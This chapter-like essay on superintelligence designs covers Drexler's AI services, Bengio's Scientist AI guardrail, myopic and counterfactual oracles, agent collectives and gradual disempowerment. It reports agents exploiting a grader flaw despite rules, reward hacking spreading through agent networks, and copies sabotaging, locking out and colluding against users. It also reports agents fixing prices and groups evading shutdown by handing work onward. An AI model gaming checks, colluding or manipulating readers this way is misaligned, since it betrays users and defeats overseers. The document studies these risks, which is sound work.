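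Drexler does not claim this would be safe. He sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects somebody to build the agents unless others prevent it. One of his examples is a system with internet access that learns by reinforcement to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid.

### Drexler's forecast in 2026

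As Drexler predicted, companies sell AI as a service that customers pay to use over the internet, like other software services. AI also does a growing share of AI research. Genewein and colleagues expect much intellectual work to become a commodity that buyers can get from interchangeable suppliers. They cite estimates that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen between 5-fold and 13-fold a year since 2023.

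Drexler was less accurate about what the companies would build. He thought it implausible that training a single system was the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving, and he expected specialised components instead. But one general language model can translate, answer medical questions and write software, and developers adapt it to particular jobs with instructions or further training. Drexler has since acknowledged that he did not expect this, and that language models may make general agents easier to build than he had thought. He has kept his main idea, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on his later work, calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity".

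Today's strongest systems are also agents, although many of their tasks are bounded. Translating a large program into another programming language, for example, has a clear beginning and end, as Drexler would expect. But it also takes a long series of decisions that depend on one another, and people now give that kind of work to agents.

### Scientist AI

The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build a system that is not an agent in any respect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it Scientist AI. It has two parts and works as follows:

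1. A world model takes in observations and proposes theories that could explain them. It gives each theory a probability instead of settling on one.
2. A second part, the inference machine, takes a question and works out the answer under each theory.
3. It combines these answers according to the theories' probabilities and reports the result, along with how uncertain it is.

Training rewards the system for explaining the data well and never for causing changes in the world. Today's assistants learn first to imitate people and then to please them or complete tasks for them.

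Scientist AI could help researchers and also act as a guardrail on other AIs by estimating how likely an agent's next action is to cause serious harm. Suppose an agent is about to install an update at a power station, and the world model has two theories of how the station's software works. The first has a 70% probability and implies a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and the second has a 30% probability and implies a 20% chance.

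Chance of harm: 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0607, or about 6%

If the operators set a limit of 1%, the guardrail would block the update. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow the update.

The guardrail would work only if the world model's theories included one close to the truth. A highly capable agent might also search for harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly rated as safe. Someone would still have to define "serious harm" and choose the limit.

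Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The leading companies have continued to build agents, so Scientist AI may be more useful as a check on their systems than as a replacement for them.

### Counting only the next answer

A less radical proposal is to keep the goal but shorten its time horizon. A "myopic" system optimizes only for near-term results, such as its score on the current question. This weakens the incentive to gather resources, because doing so usually takes effort now and brings benefits later.

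Suppose a system earns 10 points for each question it answers. It could instead skip one question, use the time to take over more computers, and then earn 15 points for each later question. If it cares about the next n questions, it compares these totals:

Answering every question: 10n

Taking the computers first: 15 × (n − 1)

A system that cares about only one question gets 10 points by answering it and none by taking the computers. If it cares about three questions, it gets 30 points either way. If it cares about five, it gets 50 points by answering and 60 by taking the computers.

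The "low-bandwidth" oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) can choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". The design also relies on a short horizon, because an oracle that cared about its total score over many questions could spread a dangerous message across a series of answers that looked harmless one at a time. An oracle that cares only about its next score gains nothing by doing this. Drexler likewise argues that a service with a bounded task would waste effort by gathering resources for later.

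A short time horizon doesn't stop a system from seeking resources that would be useful before its deadline. The agents that attacked Hugging Face each had only one test to pass, but they had days to work on it and could reach other companies' computers. Designers would therefore have to limit a system's time, computing power and permitted actions as well as its task.

Training might also leave a system with a longer-term goal than the one the training rewarded. Thompson warns that if a myopic AI became too powerful to punish, it might treat people worse than a patient one would.

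### Forecasts that make themselves true

An oracle can influence the world through its answers even if it has no other way to act. Suppose its only goal is to make accurate forecasts, and that investors read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke use an imaginary company whose profit depends partly on the forecast:

Actual profit = 0.7 × profit without a forecast + 0.6 × forecast

Without a forecast, the company would earn 6. If the oracle predicts 6, investors become more confident and the profit rises:

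Forecast of 6: 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low

Forecast of 10.5: 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, so the forecast is exactly right

An oracle that understands investors will predict 10.5 because this is the only forecast that will come true. It can make this prediction without lying or wanting the company to do well.

An oracle's most accurate forecast can also be harmful. For example, a bank might survive 90% of the time if the oracle predicted survival, but fail 95% of the time if it predicted collapse, because customers would withdraw their money. An oracle scored on accuracy would do better by predicting collapse.

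A warning should make the predicted harm less likely, because people ask about a danger in order to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle with a lot of freedom in how it phrases answers may choose words that make its prediction come true. For instance, it might describe a weak dam so reassuringly that nobody repairs it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is a "counterfactual" oracle. At occasional, random times, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone and scores it for accuracy once the outcome is known. The rest of the time, people read the answer but the oracle gets no score. Because the oracle can earn points only when nobody has read its answer, it has no reason to choose an answer for its effect on readers.

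They tried this with a small neural network and 26 imaginary companies. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts stayed hidden, but not when investors saw them. For the company above, it would learn to forecast a profit of 6, but the actual profit would be 7.8 once investors had read the forecast. This method makes the oracle somewhat less accurate but leaves it with no incentive to manipulate anyone.

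This works only for questions that a machine can score automatically. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* offers a variant in which the system plans as if nobody will read what it writes, although its answers are never hidden and people do read them.

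An oracle might also try to influence which questions people ask. Suppose it tries to maximize its average score, and gets 95% of easy questions right but only 60% of hard ones. It would raise its average by answering hard questions in a way that discouraged people from asking more of them. Bostrom suggests loading one question into the oracle, shutting it down after it answers and resetting it before the next.

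Advice raises a related problem. Suppose an adviser's score is the profit its client actually makes. One plan would earn $10 million, but the client has a 30% chance of accepting it. Another would earn $6 million, and the client has a 90% chance of accepting it.

Expected profit from the better plan: 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million

Expected profit from the more appealing plan: 0.9 × $6 million = $5.4 million

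The adviser will recommend the worse plan and has a reason to make its advice as persuasive as possible. Drexler proposes judging each plan by what it would achieve if the client followed it. The adviser would then recommend the $10 million plan and gain nothing by making it more appealing.

### An oracle in a loop

Users can turn an oracle into an agent with a short program that queries it for the best next step towards some goal, carries out the answer, sends back the result and repeats. The oracle only answers questions, but the combination pursues a goal for as long as the program runs. Soon after OpenAI first let outside programmers use its GPT-3 model in June 2020, someone connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it work by itself.

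An oracle might itself suggest a loop in which a program carries out its answers and asks it what to do next. *Tools want to become agents*, an online essay, describes asking a tool for the best plan that uses only its owner's resources. The AI is one of the most useful of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. Resetting the oracle after each answer would not stop the loop if the program kept a record of the goal and the results so far.

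### Why agents might beat tools

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would push people towards agents even if tools were safer. One reason is that people are slow. If a decision takes thirty minutes of analysis by the AI and thirty minutes of review by a person, even an infinitely fast AI could only halve the total time. A company that also removed the reviewer could decide almost at once.

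The human reviewer may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, good players at first improved on the program's choices. Branwen reports that from about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to run next, while a tool has to work with what it receives. And an agent can always decline to act, so in principle it can do anything a tool can. But this doesn't show that agency is the main source of intelligence, since language models got most of their general knowledge from pretraining.

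The commercial part of the argument has held up well. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that companies are trying to make their AIs act as agents because customers want agents. Someone who needs software would usually rather receive a working program than instructions for writing one.

But buyers don't always want the most independent system. Drexler distinguishes quick tactical decisions, where a human reviewer is a handicap, from strategic ones. A company choosing where to build a factory can spend a week considering an AI's advice, and a bad decision would hurt it far more than a slow one. Bounded components are also easier to test before release. A hospital or an insurer might pay more for a system whose possible actions it could list in advance. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow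 or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

Both oracles and agents will therefore probably find buyers, with agents dominating where speed matters and mistakes do little harm. Regulators could require human approval for particular uses, such as medical treatment or control of a power grid. It would be much harder to prevent superintelligent agents altogether while superintelligent oracles were on sale, because any customer could turn an oracle into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what to do and carries out its answers.

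## Superintelligence made of many AIs

A superintelligence might be a group of AIs, none of them vastly more able than a person. Thousands of AIs, each about as good as a human expert, could together outperform an entire research field and so meet DeepMind's definition of ASI. Drexler's network of services is an early version of this idea, but companies now build groups of agents that communicate with one another as they work.

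Genewein and colleagues consider groups of AIs a plausible route from AGI to ASI. They borrow the concept of a "group agent" from philosophy, meaning an organisation whose beliefs and aims may differ from those of its members. For example, a fully automated company might pursue market share even if none of the AIs working for it cared about that.

### Dividing a proof among a thousand agents

To work as one mind, a group has to split a task into pieces, work on many of them at once, check the results and pass them to whoever needs them. Anthropic's agents did all of this in 2026 when they wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the programming language Lean, with every step filled in so that a computer could check it. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

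*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how they did it twice. In September, dozens of agents and one researcher finished the proof in 11 days. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. A platform called Prove2Me solved this by linking each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Any agent could split a statement further, and the others could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on. The proof required 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform.

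In the second attempt, reported in November, 1,000 agents worked without the platform or a researcher's direction, with one agent leading the other 999. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, and an automatic grader checked their proofs. They finished in 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the time the first attempt took, and generated a third as much text. Team size does not explain all of this improvement, because the agents also ran on a newer model and started with 47 results proved in the first attempt.

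### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI used a larger group of agents on a problem with no known solution. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the agents found that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

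On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on several famous problems. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups to prove that blowup was impossible and others to prove that it could happen. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them.

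The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found the solution 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. The agents working on the problem exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens. Split evenly among 10,000 agents, that would be 270 messages and 13 million tokens each. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which works out to hundreds of dollars per agent.

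If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years without a break. It is hard to say how much the size of the group mattered, because the model was also significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI has not described a comparison with a smaller group. People also chose the problems, reassigned agents and decided when to pool ideas, so the group was more like a research institute with human directors than an independent mind.

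### When more agents stop helping

Adding agents shortens only the parts of a job that they can do at the same time. Suppose a project would take one agent 1,000 hours, and 100 of those hours consist of steps that must follow one another. With n agents, it takes 100 + 900 ÷ n hours:

| Agents | Hours needed | Pairs of agents that might have to coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 190 | 45 |
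| 100 | 109 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 100.9 | 499,500 |

Going from 100 agents to 1,000 saves about eight hours but creates a hundred times as many pairs of agents. With a good division of labour, most pairs never need to communicate, but some jobs are much easier to divide than others.

Searching software for security flaws is one of the easier jobs. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a team of 45 communicating agents found 266 flaws, while separate agents that could not communicate found 21 using about a quarter as many tokens. About half of the flaws the team found were in areas the separate agents did not search. In the areas both searched, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the separate agents found nine that the team missed in its much larger search.

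Writing a computer game is harder to divide, because a change to one part can break another. Anthropic gave teams of up to 80 agents 12 hours to make a fantasy game, and all the games were bad. Larger teams of older models successfully combined a smaller share of their members' work. Some newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

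Teams of AIs do better when software can test whether they have succeeded, which it can't do for a goal like making a game fun. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. The compiler cost $20,000 to produce and passed a clear test of success by building the Linux operating system.

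### A thousand copies of the same mistake

A group without an automatic test might check its answers by voting. But voting, like averaging, can't remove mistakes that the members share, and copies of one model often think alike. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their versions of the program.

If each copy of an AI answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote among 101 copies will almost always be right. Now suppose instead that every copy gets the same fifth of the questions wrong and answers 87.5% of the rest correctly. Each copy still scores 0.8 × 0.875 = 70%, but a majority vote cannot score above 80%, however many copies take part.

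A group can also fail to use what its members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts each known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Human committees make the same mistake, because discussion tends to return to what everybody already knows.

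### Four artificial societies

Writers have imagined very different societies of digital minds. Some would keep a great deal of human psychology, and others very little:

| Society | Members | How they coordinate | Human traits that survive | Human traits that fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's centralised collective | Near-identical copies of one AI | Shared goals and very fast communication | Whatever character the original AI has | Individuality and private interests |
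| DeepMind's market | Diverse specialist AIs | Prices, auctions and contracts | Trade, competition and specialisation | Any habit that makes an AI a worse supplier |
| Hutter's virtual society | Scanned human minds or AIs | Competition for computing power | Rivalry, and at first fashion and art | Goals that do not help to gain resources |
| Hanson's "Age of Em" | Copies of scanned human brains | Wages, and loyalty among copies | Love, pride, friendship and the need for rest | Being unique, and most leisure |

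Genewein and colleagues expect the centralised and market forms to suit different situations. Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from having members with different skills. Today's AI groups benefit mainly from working in parallel, because their "specialists" are often the same model with different instructions. No one yet knows whether near-identical AIs can gain much from specialising. If they can't, a market of different AIs might solve problems that a much larger collective of copies could not.

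Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* describes a society that might begin with scanned human minds in a virtual world like ours. Minds that wanted more computing power would tend to get it and could use it to copy themselves. If 1% of the population doubled its numbers every month while the rest stayed constant, that group would make up 91% of the population after ten months. Before long most members would mainly want resources, and they would limit their hostility only when peace benefited them more. Hutter suggests that a powerful world government might prevent this, but it would severely restrict individual freedom, and a society regulated that tightly might be better described as a single mind.

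*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a world of "ems", short for emulations. An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and feel as that person would. Companies would copy the most productive people, so most ems might descend from a thousand originals or fewer. If an em cost $1 an hour to run and earned $5, people would keep making copies until competition pushed the wage down to about $1. Most ems would therefore work most of the time for little more than their running costs. They would still fall in love and worry about status, and they might trust other copies of themselves as people trust close family. An em might also make a copy of itself to do an afternoon's work and then end that copy. Hanson expects many ems to regard this much as we regard forgetting an afternoon.

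Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* assumed that brain emulation would arrive before other kinds of AI could do most human jobs. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and language models already do a lot of skilled work, so the book's forecast looks unlikely. Its argument about wages still applies to any worker that an owner can copy cheaply.

### The mathematics conference

Researchers can already study small societies of language-model agents. In a Google DeepMind experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in a simulated mathematics conference (described in Jack Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). The agents worked on a shared set of 71 problems, some of which mathematicians had never solved. They could post on a public board, message one another privately and read every successful proof in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned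 that the organisers would detect it.

After 57 minutes the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library and private messages, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. Paglieri and colleagues sorted them into four groups:

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Cheated despite the rule |
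| Converts | 5 | Hesitated, then cheated under competitive pressure |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and protested |
| Unaware | 62 | Never learned about the flaw |

Some agents saw false proofs in the library and concluded that the warning was a bluff. Others gave up on honest work after cheats repeatedly beat them to a problem. The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14. They reported the flaw, complained in public and proposed repairs, and one stopped work until the organisers restored fair rules. None of this stopped the cheating, because the whistleblowers could not reject proofs and nobody was actively monitoring the complaints channel.

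*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another, using 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbours' earlier answers to a programming problem. The researchers planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a different problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

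The agents at the conference ran on the same model but behaved in opposite ways, depending partly on what they had seen. Testing one copy may therefore reveal little about how a million connected copies would behave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues more generally that a group may lack its members' safety properties. For example, a group may not be corrigible even if each of its members is. If every agent stopped when asked but first passed its unfinished work to another agent, the group's work would continue.

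### One superintelligence or many

A singleton is a single decision-maker with no rival able to challenge it. It could be one machine or a vast collective whose members all serve the same goal. Whether the first superintelligence becomes a singleton depends largely on how fast AI projects improve, because faster growth turns the same head start into a larger lead in capability. A project one month ahead of its nearest rival is only about 1.2 times as capable if capability, by some measure, grows tenfold a year, but ten times as capable if it grows tenfold a month. A sudden intelligence explosion therefore makes a singleton more likely, while slower growth leaves time for rivals to catch up, steal the technology or form alliances.

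Copies of one AI do not necessarily share a purpose. Anthropic put three copies of the same model on a shared system and told each to rewrite a program in a different programming language, without telling it about the others. The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Most runs with the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one copy locking out the others or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of those runs, one copy used force first.

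### Bargains and merged goals

Rival superintelligences would have a strong reason to avoid war, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why rational governments nevertheless sometimes fight, and the reasoning also fits AIs. Suppose two AIs both want resources worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10:

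A's expected gain from war: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

B's expected gain from war: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 of the 100 and leaves the rest to B is better for both than war. But if A believes its chance of winning is 80% and B believes its own is 60%, A will demand at least 70 and B at least 50, which adds up to more than 100. Superintelligences might avoid this mistake by sharing evidence of their strength, although each would have a reason to exaggerate. A deal can also fail because one side expects the other to break it after growing stronger.

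Two AIs that can't trust each other's promises might build a joint successor to pursue a mixture of their goals, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*. Suppose AI A values all the available metal at 80 and all the energy at 20, while AI B values them the other way round. If they split everything equally, each gets 50. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would use the metal for A's goal and the energy for B's, and each would get 80. Both AIs would need a way to verify that the successor had the agreed goals.

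People would benefit from such a bargain only if one of the AIs cared about them or if people still had something to offer. Anthropic's experiments include small examples of AIs reaching agreements at people's expense. In several Mythos 5 runs, the three copies agreed to a contest to decide which language performed best. One copy looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. In another experiment, between three and eight agents played competing sellers. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

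### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people might lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe and repeat them. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests.

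A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content, but one that gets most of it from automated companies can neglect them without losing much revenue. It may also stop fearing strikes or a disobedient army. Companies with AI managers could then lobby the government for laws that suit them, while AI-made news and entertainment persuaded people that the changes were normal. Each step might be legal and even popular, and the AIs might all be doing what their owners had asked.

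The decline could be hard to notice because people might be getting richer. Suppose that human and AI incomes both start at 100, human income doubles over ten years and AI income doubles every year:

Human share at the start: 100 ÷ (100 + 100) = 50%

Human share after ten years: 200 ÷ (200 + 102,400) = 0.2%

People could buy twice as much of anything AI made cheaply. But they might always be outbid for land or energy, and their spending would hardly influence what companies produced.

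Critics can reply that people could keep power without working, because they could own the automated companies, collect the profits and still vote. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. Norway remained a democracy after oil made its government rich. These examples are encouraging, but both come from states that still need workers and soldiers. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that people should secure their legal rights and a share of AI profits while governments still depend on them.

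Another objection is that faithful AIs would warn people about the problem and help them organise against it. That would make the decline easier to see, but competition could still drive it. A company that let people make its decisions might lose customers to one that didn't, even if both companies' directors would prefer to keep people in charge. Governments have restrained this kind of competition before, for instance by banning child labour. They could also require human control of important decisions, although a country that did so alone might fear falling behind its rivals.
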